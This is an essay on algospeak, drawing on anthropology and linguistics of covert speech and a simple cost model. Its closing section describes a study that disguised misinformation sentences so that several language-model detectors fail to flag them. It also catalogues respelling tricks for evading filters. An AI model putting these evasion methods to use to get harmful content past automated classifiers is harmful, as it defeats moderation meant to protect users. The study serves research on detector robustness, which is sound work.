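# Algospeak and evasion of automated moderation as evidence of overreach

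## What algospeak is and what overreach can mean

Algospeak is wording that people alter or replace so that other people still understand it but automated moderation does not act on it. Automated moderation is software that social media companies use to score posts and then remove them, show them to fewer people, cut off their advertising income or label them, with or without a human reviewer. The best-known example is "unalive", for "kill" or "dead". Others are "seggs" for sex, "leg booty" for LGBTQ, "accountant" for sex worker, and the corn emoji for porn. "Le dollar bean", for "lesbian", arose when people typed "le$bian" in the hope of getting past a filter, TikTok's text-to-speech voice read the dollar sign aloud, and users adopted the result. The term covers evasion of both real and imagined moderation, so someone who writes "seggs" on a site that doesn't moderate the word "sex" is still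 using algospeak.

Merriam-Webster's *algospeak* entry dates the word's first online use to 2021, and The Quint's *Algospeak the simplest way to bypass algorithms on social media* traces the present sense to a tweet from December of that year. David Wilton (2025), in his word history *algospeak*, found an older tweet from 13 May 2016. It was about filter bubbles, the narrowing of what a feed shows its reader, so the writer probably meant talk about algorithms rather than code words. Few people knew the term until 8 April 2022, when the Washington Post published Taylor Lorenz's *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time*. Urban Dictionary had an entry the same day.

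People spoke in code around the powerful long before computers or the word "algospeak" existed. Online, the practice goes back at least to leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols ("1337" for "leet"). HowStuffWorks traces leetspeak to the bulletin boards of the 1980s, where some users wanted to evade moderation. In the 1990s the online service AOL ran a profanity filter in its chat rooms, and users responded with creative spellings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, recalls that the filter also stopped Vietnamese users from mentioning friends named Phuc, a name that looks like a deliberate misspelling of a swear word. Evasion can lead to such mistakes because each disguised spelling that engineers add to a filter widens the range of innocent words it can block.

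### From rule to appeal

Suppose someone posts "My brother killed himself in March" on a platform that bans encouraging suicide. A classifier, which is a program trained on past human decisions, scores how likely the post is to break that rule, say 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Engineers have set a threshold of 0.7, so the system acts. It may remove the post, demote it (show it to fewer people), demonetise it (stop it earning advertising money) or pass it to a human reviewer. The company may then notify the author and give a reason, and the author may be able to appeal. If the author had written "unalived himself", a classifier unfamiliar with the word might have given the post a score of 0.3, and the system would not have acted.

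Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same division of labour on Facebook and Instagram. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to reviewers, whose decisions are then used as training data. Cruder systems don't score posts at all. Ángel Díaz, who teaches law at UCLA, told Lorenz that moderation marketed as sophisticated machine learning is often just a list of words, though audits would be needed to establish whether today's platforms keep such lists.

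Demotion is the hardest moderation action for an author to detect, because a demoted post merely does badly, as most posts do. Users call it a shadowban when a platform demotes them without telling them. They worry about this most on TikTok, where an algorithm picks most of what people see and a large following doesn't guarantee an audience. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) now requires platforms to give users specific reasons for demotion and demonetisation as well as for removal, and to accept complaints about these decisions free of charge for at least six months afterwards. All but the smallest providers must also publish, at least once a year, indicators of how accurate their automated tools are.

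### Thresholds and mistakes

No threshold removes every mistake, because the scores of innocent and rule-breaking posts overlap. Someone grieving a brother's suicide uses many of the same words as someone who urges strangers to kill themselves. If engineers lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, the system acts on more of the posts that break the rules, so it produces fewer false negatives (forbidden posts that moderation misses). But it also acts on every innocent post that scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which produces more false positives (permitted posts that moderation acts against). Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

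Google faced this choice in 2004, when SafeSearch, its optional filter for explicit results, blocked the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" contains "sex". Smith (2016), in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, quotes Google's Matt Cutts, who defended the filter at the time by saying that people who had opted in were mostly content for it to err on the conservative side. That defence is reasonable for a filter that readers switch on for themselves, but weaker for one that a platform imposes on writers, who are harmed by the false positives and never chose the setting.

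A classifier can be right about almost every post and still be wrong about half the time when it acts. The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real platform. Of 1,000,000 posts, 1% break the rules, which makes 10,000 forbidden posts and 990,000 innocent ones. The classifier catches 90% of the forbidden posts, or 9,000, and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, or 9,900. Precision is the share of moderation actions that were correct under the platform's own rules, and here it is 9,000 out of 18,900, about 48%. Yet 99% of innocent posts pass. In general, if a share *p* of posts break the rules, and the classifier catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest,

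precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The low figure comes from the rarity of forbidden posts. If 10% of posts broke the rules, the same classifier would have a precision of 91%. Moving the threshold changes *r* and *f* together, as in these equally invented variants of the first case:

| Threshold | Forbidden posts caught | Forbidden posts missed | Innocent posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
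| Lower | 9,700 | 300 | 29,700 | 25% |
| As above | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Higher | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,980 | 78% |

Wrongful flags can be a common experience for users even when a platform lets 99% of innocent posts through. Someone who writes 100 innocent posts a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrongful flag, has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. In practice, mistakes are probably concentrated among people whose usual subjects resemble forbidden ones, such as sex educators or the bereaved. These people have the most to gain from respelling a word.

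A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes newer systems that can interpret code words, emoji and regional slang. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how precise the systems are. Meta states that it is changing only how it enforces its rules.

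### Three senses of overreach

People who say that moderation "goes too far" may be complaining about the enforcement, the rule or the authority behind it.

Miscalibration is overreach in enforcement, meaning too many false positives by the platform's own rules. In April 1996 the RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on computer failures, reported that Doug Blackie had tried to register with AOL from the English town of Scunthorpe. The program rejected the town's name, which contains an obscenity, but accepted "Sconthorpe". AOL had no policy against the name, and its spokeswoman told the local paper that technicians were working to remove the block.

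An overbroad rule forbids speech that the platform has no good reason to forbid, even if the platform enforces it without error. In late 1995 AOL banned the word "breast" and removed the profiles of cancer patients who had used it. According to a newspaper report preserved in Elon University's *Give us a break! Must we have “hooter cancer survivors?”*, AOL lifted the ban after complaints and called it an error. Whether the removals themselves were errors depends on which rule is applied. They were false positives under AOL's general prohibition of "obscene or vulgar language", but accurate under the narrower instruction to purge "breast", which was itself overbroad. The same ambiguity arises whenever a company translates a broad policy into a list of words, and it is one reason to be careful with claims that a filter "made a mistake".

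Illegitimacy is overreach in authority, when a platform makes or applies a rule without publishing it, giving reasons, allowing appeals or having some other rightful basis. EPIC (1995), an American privacy group, published a complaint, dating from the same months, that AOL had never disclosed the list of "vulgar" words it screened. Most of the words were classic profanity, and few members would have objected to the list itself, but they had no way of knowing what was on it. AOL also censored titles from a video company's catalogue if they contained words such as "black", "young" or "straight", which no member could have guessed from a ban on vulgarity.

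EFF makes this objection to present-day platforms. It grants that they have a legal right to moderate and that every conversational space needs house rules, but it compares a creator to an employee whose boss docks wages for breaking undisclosed rules. Platforms reply that spammers would exploit published criteria. EFF answers that good security does not depend on an adversary's ignorance. The security analogy is imperfect, because a well-designed lock is secure even when its design is public, as long as the key is secret, whereas a word filter has no key, and anyone who knows the list can evade it. But the platforms' reply justifies withholding only the exact criteria, not notice to a person whose post they have already demoted.

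A platform can have any one of the three failings without the others. One platform might openly forbid every mention of suicide, explain why, hear appeals and never misapply the rule. Its precision would be 100%, but a support group for families bereaved by suicide still could not talk there, and an appeal would not help because the reviewer would apply the same rule. A second platform might forbid only direct threats, publish that rule and correct its errors on appeal, while its classifier keeps flagging people who talk about video games. A third might accurately remove only genuine threats but never tell anyone that it had acted or why. Precision figures would reveal only the second platform's failing, since they take the platform's rules as given.

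### Four readings of evasion

Suppose thousands of people write "unalive" to avoid moderation. Their reasons for avoiding it determine whether this is evidence of overreach, and in which of the three senses.

People who use algospeak may be justifiably resisting moderation, disguising speech that the rules permit, or ought to permit, because they expect to be penalized for the plain wording. Kathryn Cross, who founded a company that stores umbilical cord blood, told Lorenz that she respells "period" and "vagina" in her TikTok captions and dislikes how unprofessional it looks. She presumably does it because she expects worse from the correct spelling. Dictionary.com's entry for *algospeak* includes this reading: algorithms often flag permitted posts, and communities adopt coded language because they know this happens.

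Users who cannot see a platform's rules form folk theories, which are beliefs about how its system works based on experience and hearsay. These beliefs may be false. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of algospeak by linguists, reports that people now censor themselves even on sites like Tumblr that do not monitor text. It also quotes a Reddit user who had written "drugs" as "dřgś" in about five videos and had none removed. The disguise may have worked, or the platform may not remove videos for using the word. A mistaken folk theory is not evidence of miscalibration, though it may count towards illegitimacy if the platform's secrecy sustains it.

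Platforms have most reason to fear that algospeak conceals harm. Pro-anorexia communities have long respelled the terms that moderators restrict. In 2021 anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party", and influencers on Instagram called vaccinated people "swimmers". In these cases, evasion suggests that a rule has reached its intended target, or at least that the target expects it to. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future argues in Lorenz that people who organise real harm are good at getting around filters, so word-based moderation mostly burdens everybody else. That would be a serious charge if true, but supporting it requires a count of the harmful posts that filters stop, which successful evasions cannot provide.

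Finally, people may use the wording out of habit or because it is fashionable. "Unalive" owes much of its popularity to a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon in which Deadpool uses it to avoid "the k-word", and Hughes and colleagues note that people now use it as ordinary slang. A teenager who picked it up from friends may not be thinking about filters.

A single phrase can support several of these readings. In January 2025, "cute winter boots" spread on TikTok as code for resistance to the second Trump administration. Wilton quotes a video offering safety tips for people exercising their First Amendment rights in their boots, and an Urban Dictionary entry defining the boots as guns. Wilton adds that the phrase exploited TikTok's preference for videos about products. If so, some people used it to reach a larger audience, whether or not they feared moderation.

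## Anthropology and linguistics of covert speech under domination

Anthropologists and linguists had studied disguised speech for decades before algospeak appeared. Their subjects included slaves, peasants, prisoners and writers under state censorship, many of whom risked far harsher punishment than having a video demoted. James C. Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, developed the best-known version of the idea that covert speech reveals something about power.

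### Scott on hidden transcripts

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguishes the public transcript, the open interaction between subordinates and the powerful, from the hidden transcript, what subordinates say when nobody with power over them can hear. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), an essay on the book, considers this distinction its central innovation. A tenant who praises his landlord to his face and curses him at home contributes to both transcripts. Scott writes that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask," a line Cochrane quotes in *Thought Provokers*, by which he means that public deference grows more stereotyped as the gap in power widens.

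People also say some things in public but in disguise. A rumour has no author for a landlord to punish, and a folktale about revenge can pass for entertainment. A euphemism lets the speaker deny the offensive meaning. An anonymous letter can threaten a gamekeeper openly because it hides the sender. Algospeak is also disguised public speech, since anyone can read it.

In *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups*, a chapter of the book, Scott calls all low-profile struggle "infrapolitics", in deeds as well as words. The term alludes to infrared light, which is invisible, and to infrastructure, because he thinks open protest depends on infrapolitics. Peasants who squat on an estate a few at a time want the same land as peasants who invade it in a crowd, but they never announce a claim that soldiers could suppress.

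Scott's most detailed case in the chapter is poaching in early eighteenth-century England, which he takes from the historian E. P. Thompson. Villagers had long grazed animals, cut turf, hunted and gathered firewood in the forests, but landowners and the Crown began to treat these resources as exclusively theirs. The villagers could not win in court or in a fight, so they went on taking what they considered their own, often at night. Custom still allowed them to take dead wood, so some secretly stripped a ring of bark from a living tree just below ground level, waited for the tree to die, and then openly carried it off. Others hid green branches inside bundles of dead ones and, if nobody stopped them, added more the next time. Parliament eventually made it a capital offence to go about the forest at night with a blackened face.

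The villagers left few records of what they thought, so Scott infers most of it from what they did, though some evidence is more direct. When a blacksmith was accused of breaking a dam built to make a fish pond, the prosecution could not find a witness within five miles. Two deer-stealers who were about to hang, and had nothing left to lose, said that deer were wild beasts which the poor as well as the rich might lawfully use.

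Scott uses such cases to argue that obedience is poor evidence of consent. *Theorizing Everyday Resistance and Political Transformation*, in *American Anthropologist*, explains that the persistence of hidden transcripts counts against a diagnosis of what Marxists call false consciousness, a failure to see one's own oppression. Villagers who mock their landlord in private evidently see theirs, so if they still bow to him in public, prudence is the more likely reason. An observer who saw only the public transcript might mistake their obedience for false consciousness or for acceptance of the new property law.

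However, Scott does not draw this conclusion from disguise alone. He writes that his account of how subordinates test limits holds only where most of them comply because surveillance and punishment make it prudent, rather than because they accept the rulers' norms. He is willing to assume this about slavery, serfdom and caste, but says only that it may hold for teachers and students or bosses and workers. Anyone who applies his account to platforms therefore needs separate evidence that users reject the rules.

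His fieldwork in Malaysia shows what such evidence might look like. *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989) describes an Islamic tithe of a tenth of the harvest, which was local and voluntary until 1960. Provincial authorities then took it over and made farmers register their land and yields. Farmers responded by hiding fields, under-reporting crops and handing over damp rice mixed with stones, but nobody rioted or even petitioned. In Scott's sample, they delivered less than a fifth of what the law required, or under 2% of the harvest. This is hard to explain as simply a wish to keep their rice, because most villagers still gave voluntary tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers. They also complained that wealthy businessmen and landlords who didn't farm escaped the official tithe, and that not one sack had come back to the village for the poor.

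This argument depends mostly on the private gifts, because the evasion by itself fits greed as well as principle. The amount of evasion is no better a guide, because it varies with need and enforcement. In Prussia in 1836, a bad year, 150,000 of 207,000 prosecutions were for forest crimes, and Scott notes that such offences rose when food was expensive, wages were low or the winter was severe. A severe winter doesn't make a forest law more unjust, though it may make the injustice harder to bear.

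### Resistance as a diagnostic of power

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod (1990), in *The Romance of Resistance*, thought that scholars, herself included, had romanticized resistance by reading every small defiance as a sign that power was failing and the human spirit could not be crushed. She proposed using resistance as a "diagnostic of power" instead. Michel Foucault had written that where there is power, there is resistance. Abu-Lughod reversed this, arguing that where people resist, some power must be at work, and that how they resist helps to identify it.

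She had lived with the Awlad ʿAli, Bedouins settled in Egypt's Western Desert, from the late 1970s. The women she knew smoked in secret and put out their cigarettes when children warned them that men were coming. They told folktales that ridiculed men, and they recited short poems to people close to them about love and vulnerability, feelings that the code of honour required them to deny. They also fought against marriages. One old woman recalled how, some sixty years earlier, her relatives had promised her to a first cousin and slaughtered sheep to seal the agreement. Her father threatened her with a gun when she screamed. She sat by a ravine asking spirits to possess her and went twelve days without eating. She tipped the black dye for her wedding tent over her head and finally ran to her mother's brother, and the wedding never took place.

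Abu-Lughod can work out quite exactly where power lies from the marriage stories. Girls sang songs against unwanted husbands, singling out old men and their own fathers' brothers' sons. Both kinds of suitor tended to have ties to a girl's father that made them hard to refuse. The songs therefore point to older male relatives' control of marriage, and specifically to the obligations among men that made this control hardest to escape. Similarly, secret cigarettes point to restrictions on daily conduct, and love poems to a moral code governing which feelings a respectable person may show.

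A dispute about nightgowns shows why the diagnosis isn't a moral verdict. Two adolescent girls bought negligees from a peddler, and their grandmothers threatened to burn them. One grandmother put a negligee on over her clothes and danced around the room, making everyone laugh. By 1987 brides routinely displayed such things, and the quarrel had moved on to bras, cosmetics and bobby pins. The girls were resisting their elders, but Abu-Lughod argues that they were also tying themselves to a new kind of power, because they were making themselves attractive to husbands who controlled the money when households had to buy more and more of what they used. The lingerie is evidence of both the old authority and the new dependence, but it doesn't show which was worse or whether the grandmothers were wrong.

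The men are an even plainer case, since they avoided conscription and taxes, crossed borders illegally and smuggled. Abu-Lughod interprets all of this as a response to the particular methods the Egyptian state was using to absorb them, such as inspection, registration and taxation. Her analysis could be right even if the taxes were fair.

Applied to "seggs", this approach would suggest a control that targets sexual vocabulary by matching text rather than meaning, which helps an investigator know where to look. But the women in Abu-Lughod's study knew who was controlling them and what he had forbidden, while a TikTok user often has to guess. The respelling is therefore evidence of what users believe the platform does, which may differ from what it actually does.

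### How codes hide and signal

Scott and Abu-Lughod say little about how one listener understands a code while another misses it. Two accounts from the study of language are more helpful on this, and they give different reasons for having a code.

In *Anti-languages* (1976), the linguist M. A. K. Halliday describes the speech of anti-societies, which people set up within a society as conscious alternatives to it. His cases include the vagabonds of Elizabethan England, the Calcutta underworld and Polish prisoners. Speakers of an anti-language mostly keep the grammar of the ordinary language and replace its vocabulary, above all in the areas that matter most to them. They often have more words for the same thing, such as the police, than secrecy requires. Halliday argues that the words also express solidarity and sustain a social world with its own values and ranks, which newcomers join as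 they learn the words.

On this account, people may keep inventing and using code words even when nobody is monitoring them, so the number of words a community has for "police" doesn't necessarily show how heavily it is policed. Most algospeak is far too limited to be an anti-language, since a few dozen substitutions in ordinary English don't create an alternative society. But users who adopted "le dollar bean" after a text-to-speech voice misread "le$bian" were sharing a joke that works just as well on a site that has never suppressed the word "lesbian".

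The poet and scholar Lev Loseff (1984), in *On the Beneficence of Censorship*, studied Aesopian language, the veiled writing with which Russian authors got past tsarist and then Soviet censors. The name comes from Aesop's fables and dates from the 1860s. Loseff had practised it himself before he had to leave Leningrad in 1976. He divides a text *T* into three parts:

*T* = *T*c + *T*nc + *N*.

Here *T*c is material that a censor accepts, *T*nc is material that a censor would cut, and *N* is noise, such as clumsy phrasing or irrelevant detail. An effective censor removes *T*nc but leaves the noise in, because his job is to judge a book's politics, not its style. If a writer can make the forbidden content look like bad writing, the censor will pass it, and an informed reader will wonder why a competent author has suddenly become so clumsy. In the ideal case, the censor removes nothing, and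 the reader receives the whole message and also recognises the acceptable material as padding for the censor's benefit.

To do this the writer needs what Loseff calls screens, which conceal the hidden meaning from the censor, and markers, which alert the reader to it. Loseff illustrates them with a phone call between two dissidents. One asks for something good to read, and the other offers "Old Man Arkhip and Lyonka", a story by Maxim Gorky. The screen is Gorky's standing as an officially approved writer. One marker is that it is odd to lend a friend a story everyone has known since school. Another is the sound of the Russian title, *Ded Arkhip i Lyonka*, which suggests Solzhenitsyn's banned *Gulag Archipelago*. The same element can serve as both screen and marker. Bella Akhmadulina called a poem "Saint Bartholomew's Night", after the massacre of French Protestants in 1572. The title could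 persuade a censor that the poem was about history, and lead a reader who knew its wider use to think of the present.

The dollar sign in "le$bian" is both a screen and a marker, since it breaks the string of letters that a filter looks for and shows the reader that the writer expected a filter. "Unalive" works similarly. A classifier that was not trained on the word treats it as noise, while its odd construction makes a human reader pause and understand. Some Soviet writers also exploited gaps in vocabulary. The critic Arkady Belinkov insulted Mikhail Sholokhov, a novelist favoured by the regime, by alluding to him in words so obscure that Loseff could not find them in the standard dictionaries, and the censors passed two editions of Belinkov's book.

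According to Loseff, an Aesopian poem usually told its readers something they already believed, for instance that Solzhenitsyn was a good writer, whereas a spy's code carries specific facts, such as the location of a missile. He concludes that readers valued the experience of watching a clever author beat a powerful institution, and he compares them to a circus audience watching a tightrope walker. If he is right, a flourishing code doesn't show that censors are keeping people ignorant, because the public may already know the things it isn't allowed to read.

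Loseff also does not use the code to prove that the censorship went too far. He has better evidence in the censorship procedures. He lists the stages a manuscript had to pass, from the author's self-censorship through editors and state bodies to the Communist Party. He recalls needing the Soviet fishing ministry's permission to publish a children's story because it mentioned in passing that the hero's father fished in the North Atlantic. These procedures would show that the system was absurdly overbroad even if no Russian author had ever written in code.

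### Intention, consent and the safety valve

Loseff also discusses a poem in a children's magazine about a starling who flies abroad to escape the frost and misses his friends. Adult readers took it to be about emigration. They may have been right, but it could also have been an ordinary children's poem about a migrating bird. A reader who expects codes will find them, whether or not the author put them there. Scott admits that, without access to a hidden transcript, a scholar has to search for guilty meanings much as an experienced censor would.

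The linguistic anthropologist Susan Gal made this difficulty a general objection in her 1995 review of Scott's book. The languagehat blog post *Language and the “Arts of Resistance”* excerpts her review at length. Scott associates power with freedom of expression and weakness with veiled speech, but Gal answers that in many societies the powerful hold back. Malagasy men speak indirectly and allusively, Wolof nobles in West Africa cultivate inarticulate and even ungrammatical speech, and high-status Javanese mute their gestures. Powerful people also use euphemisms, as Soviet officials did when they called a reign of terror a "personality cult" and a military occupation "brotherly assistance". The effect of a form of speech depends on what people in that society believe about language, so nobody can infer resistance from a euphemism alone.

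Scott could reply that he doesn't rely on form alone, since he also knows about the gallows speech and the private gifts. Gal allows that his examples of resistance may be well chosen, but she objects to his general theory. How strongly her objection applies to algospeak depends on the word. Few people would write "s3x" merely to be polite or dignified, so the spelling is fairly good evidence that the writer, or someone the writer copied, had a filter in mind. "Unalive" is harder to interpret because English speakers have always had softer words for death. A teenager who says "unalived" at a funeral may mean exactly what an older relative means by "passed away".

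The political theorist Timothy Mitchell raised a different objection in *Everyday Metaphors of Power* (1990), an article about Scott's earlier work on Malaysian peasants. He argued that Scott splits a person into a mind and a body, so that power controls the peasant's behaviour while the mind stays free and is not deceived. Mitchell thought this account misses much of how modern power works, because power also shapes the people it acts on, and one of its effects is the impression of a private self facing an external order. There may therefore be no inner opinion untouched by power for the hidden transcript to record.

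Scott's chapter rejects any strict separation between what people think and what they do, and says that talk about customary rights helped to shape poaching. Yet he still assumes that subordinates hold a view different from the one they perform. That is plausible for men about to hang for stealing deer, but less so for someone who has written "unalive" since the age of twelve and uses it on sites that don't moderate text. Such a person isn't suppressing the word "kill" in any ordinary sense. This could be a deeper effect of moderation than fear, or a change in slang that happened to begin with moderation, and the word alone gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

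Other critics accept that covert speech expresses real discontent but think it helps the powerful by letting people vent. The sociologist Barrington Moore wrote that fantasies of revenge can preserve domination by using up energy harmlessly. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, said the holidays that masters allowed were safety valves. Loseff's circus audience, which goes home satisfied, fits this idea well. Duccio Colombo, writing on Soviet literature, reports the harsher opinion that Aesopian language served the regime because the regime needed people only to learn to lie, not to believe what they said.

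Scott has several replies to the safety-valve idea. Most of the psychological experiments he knows of suggest that people who have been unjustly thwarted feel little relief unless they can directly hurt the person responsible, and that aggressive fantasy makes real aggression more likely. He also points out that many revolts began during carnivals, which were supposed to prevent them, and that poaching supplied venison as well as a way to vent. Abu-Lughod adds that the safety-valve idea treats society as a machine and people's actions as its functional parts. The historical record doesn't settle the matter in Scott's favour, though. *Anger in Repressive Regimes* (2004) uses the case of Central Europe after 1980 to argue that long-suppressed anger need not explode and that protest there took satirical and carnival-like forms.

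The safety-valve objection has limited bearing on the question of overreach, because it concerns the effects of covert speech, while the evidence lies in its causes. A slave's song about freedom is no weaker as evidence of discontent if singing it calms him down. But investigators of platforms should worry about one effect, which is that evasion can replace open complaint. Scott says that Malaysian farmers had no reason to protest against the tithe when quiet evasion achieved the same result. Likewise, a sex educator who can get her video through by writing "seggs" has less reason to appeal or complain. If many people do this, a platform could receive few complaints about a filter that works badly, and its managers might take the silence for approval.

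### From subjects to users

This applies to social media only to the extent that platform users resemble Scott's and Loseff's subjects. The most obvious difference is the penalty. An English poacher could be hanged, and a Soviet writer could be exiled. A platform can take away a user's post, audience, income or account, which is serious for someone who lives off her videos but isn't comparable to death or exile. Evasion has also become easier. A man who strips the bark from a tree at night probably has a strong reason, because doing so takes effort and nerve. Typing "unalive" takes no longer than typing "killed", so a vague rumour about filters is enough to prompt it.

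Users can also leave, which serfs and slaves could do only at great risk. This makes it more plausible that those who stay accept the rules on the whole, although a creator can't take her followers with her and may stay because of them. Users who think TikTok's rules are foolish can also say so openly, in a newspaper, to a legislator, and often on TikTok. Scott thinks that open political action captures much of what matters in liberal democracies, and that infrapolitics matters most where people cannot safely object. Not everyone can speak this freely, and users of the Chinese internet who write in code to get around state censorship are much closer to Loseff's authors. But where users can speak freely, researchers can ask them what they think of the rules, which Scott could not do with eighteenth-century cottagers.

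A more interesting difference is who is deceived. The poacher hid his green branches from a landowner who objected to his taking them. The algospeak writer deceives a machine, and the people who wrote the rule may not object to the post at all. The man who writes that his brother "unalived himself in March", on a platform that bans only the encouragement of suicide, has broken no rule. A member of the policy team who read the post would probably want it to stay up. He and the company agree about what he may say, and he is working around a tool that he expects to flag the post wrongly. Scott's framework doesn't really fit this case, because in it the two sides want opposite things. Such evasion may be evidence that the tool is miscalibrated, even when the writer disputes neither the rule nor anyone's authority to make it.

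Algospeak is also unusually visible. Villagers kept their talk from the landlord, and Loseff left some of his best examples out of his book because explaining them could have harmed writers still living in the Soviet Union. "Unalive", by contrast, is now in dictionaries, and any engineer can add it to a filter. When a company leaves a famous code word alone, it may be tolerating the speech behind it. Scott saw something similar in Malaysia, where the authorities could have collected more of the tithe but judged that prosecuting thousands of Muslim voters would hurt the ruling party too much. Such tolerance would suggest that the company doesn't consider most of the speech harmful. But the company may just as well be slow to act, or may already be secretly demoting posts that use the word.

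Finally, many users have a commercial motive. Scott insists that poachers and tax evaders can benefit personally and still be resisting, but his definition requires that they intend either to resist a more powerful class's claims on them or to press their own claims against that class. A creator who respells a word to keep her advertising income may intend neither, and Abu-Lughod's girls with their nightgowns are a better comparison than Scott's poachers. The creator evades the filter to stay in the system of recommendations and advertising, and the more she succeeds, the more she depends on it. Even openly political art can have this double character. Katarzyna Syska (2026), in *Między cenzurą a subwersją* ("Between censorship and subversion"), finds that the fairy-tale form of a Russian anti-war play from 2023 both circumvents censorship and disciplines the play's characters.

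### The missing premise

Thieves and smugglers speak in code, and they have good reason to whether or not the law is just. Halliday's Calcutta underworld needed its words for the police however the police behaved. So the fact that people disguise certain speech to get it past a rule does not by itself show that the rule, or its enforcement, goes too far. That conclusion also requires what may be called the entitlement premise, which is that the people who disguised their speech had a right to say the same thing openly.

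Scott's best cases are persuasive because he supplies this premise separately. The villagers who took firewood had used the forest for generations before anyone called it theft. The Malaysian farmers who cheated on their taxes could point out that landlords paid nothing and that the village got nothing back. Without those facts, the two cases would only show people stealing and evading taxes.

On a platform, the premise takes a different form for each sense of overreach. For miscalibration, the relevant right comes from the platform's own rules, so the test is whether they permit the plain wording. For an overbroad rule, the test is whether the reasons for forbidding the speech are good enough. A charge of illegitimacy can succeed even when the speech deserves to be removed. A spammer has no right to send spam, but he may still have a right to know that the platform has acted against him.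 That right depends on tests of rightful authority, not on what he wrote.

A community's support for people who evade a rule does not show that the rule overreaches. Scott is impressed that no neighbour would testify against the blacksmith, but their silence shows only that they thought he was in the right. Members of a pro-anorexia forum may be just as loyal to one another and just as sure that the moderators are persecuting them.

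## A model of when evasion is informative

People who are allowed to speak plainly will use a code word only if it seems worth the trouble. A simple model of that decision helps separate what evasion shows about a platform from what it shows about its users.

### The choice to use code

Suppose a creator who earns money from her videos wants to talk about suicide. She believes there is a chance *b* that the platform will penalise the plain wording, and a penalty would cost her *L*. A code word would cost her *C* in effort, embarrassment and viewers who don't understand it. If she expects the code to work every time, she will use it when

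*bL* > *C*.

In an invented example, she thinks the chance is 10% and would lose $200, so her expected loss is $20 and a code word that costs her $10 is worth using. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $2, and she would speak plainly if she knew it. She breaks even when the chance is *C*/*L*, which here is $10/$200, or 5%.

The platform's actual error rate is not in the formula and matters only through *b*, for instance when a friend complains that the platform took down her video. If engineers cut the error rate by 90% overnight, the creator would keep using code until she heard about it. Stakes matter directly. A creator with $2,000 to lose breaks even at a 0.5% chance of a penalty, so she will use code even if she knows that the true chance is 1%. A hobbyist with $20 at stake won't bother unless he thinks a penalty is more likely than not. Two topics under the same filter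 could therefore attract very different amounts of algospeak just because more professionals discuss one of them.

The value of *b* also does not distinguish mistaken penalties from deserved ones. An anti-vaccine group that expects a platform to enforce its rules correctly makes the same calculation as a bereaved brother who fears a false positive.

The drawbacks of using coded words are easy to underrate. Muse by Clios' *A Brand Primer on 'Algospeak,' the Covert Language Shaping Online Chatter*, an article for advertisers, reports that many visitors were appalled by a museum label that said Kurt Cobain "un-alived himself at 27". A creator who describes her own brother's death this way may feel embarrassed. If she does it anyway, she probably believes fairly strongly that moderation would penalize the plain word, or has a lot to lose if it did.

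Lawyers have a similar theory about the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear punishment. Schauer (1978) gave the theory its standard form in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) explains that, under this theory, rational people must allow for a court wrongly ruling against them even when they know their conduct is lawful. Economists add that people facing unpredictable liability tend to "overcomply", taking more care than the law requires. The theory explains how false positives could lead to algospeak. The reverse inference, from algospeak to false positives, is much weaker, because rumours and deserved penalties can cause the same fear.

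### Being understood and being detected

How much a code word hinders communication depends partly on how many people can understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) build a theory around this in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They define algospeak as deliberately altering the surface of one's words, through spelling, vocabulary, sound, grammar or symbols, so that the intended audience can still recover the meaning but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. This is narrower than ordinary usage because it excludes people who use a code word from habit.

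Let *d* be the amount of alteration, *U*(*d*) the share of readers who still understand, and *D*(*d*) the chance that a detector flags the text. The writer picks the *d* that maximises

*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)).

With the creator's figures, plain wording scores 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. A code word that loses 5% of her viewers and never gets caught scores 0.95. If the video is worth $200, that is $190 instead of $180, the same $10 advantage as before. A disguise heavy enough to lose half her viewers would score at most 0.50. Fillies and colleagues expect understanding and detection both to fall along S-shaped curves as alteration increases, and they call the point beyond which most readers lose the meaning "majority understandable modulation". That point comes later for communities with many shared references. They describe the writer as a malicious actor seeking reach, but the formula would be the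 same for a sex educator.

To test the theory, the researchers wrote 20 short English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and checked that the language model GPT-4o recognised each as misinformation. GPT-4o also identified the six words in each sentence that most influenced its classification. Starting with the most influential words, one researcher then disguised each sentence using seven methods at five levels of alteration, from about 10% to about 50%, which gave 700 items. Seven language models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o, Llama and Grok, acted as detectors, judging whether each item contained misinformation, and as readers, trying to restore the original words. A restoration counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

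Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of seven models and seven methods, and restoration fell significantly in 33. The trade-off between evading detection and being understood therefore appeared in most combinations, though understanding declined less consistently than detection.

Models sometimes flagged an item even though they could not restore its words. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model can react to an anomalous pattern without recovering the meaning. Such a model might also flag people who use coded language innocently. The experiment can't show whether it would, because all 20 original sentences were misinformation, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

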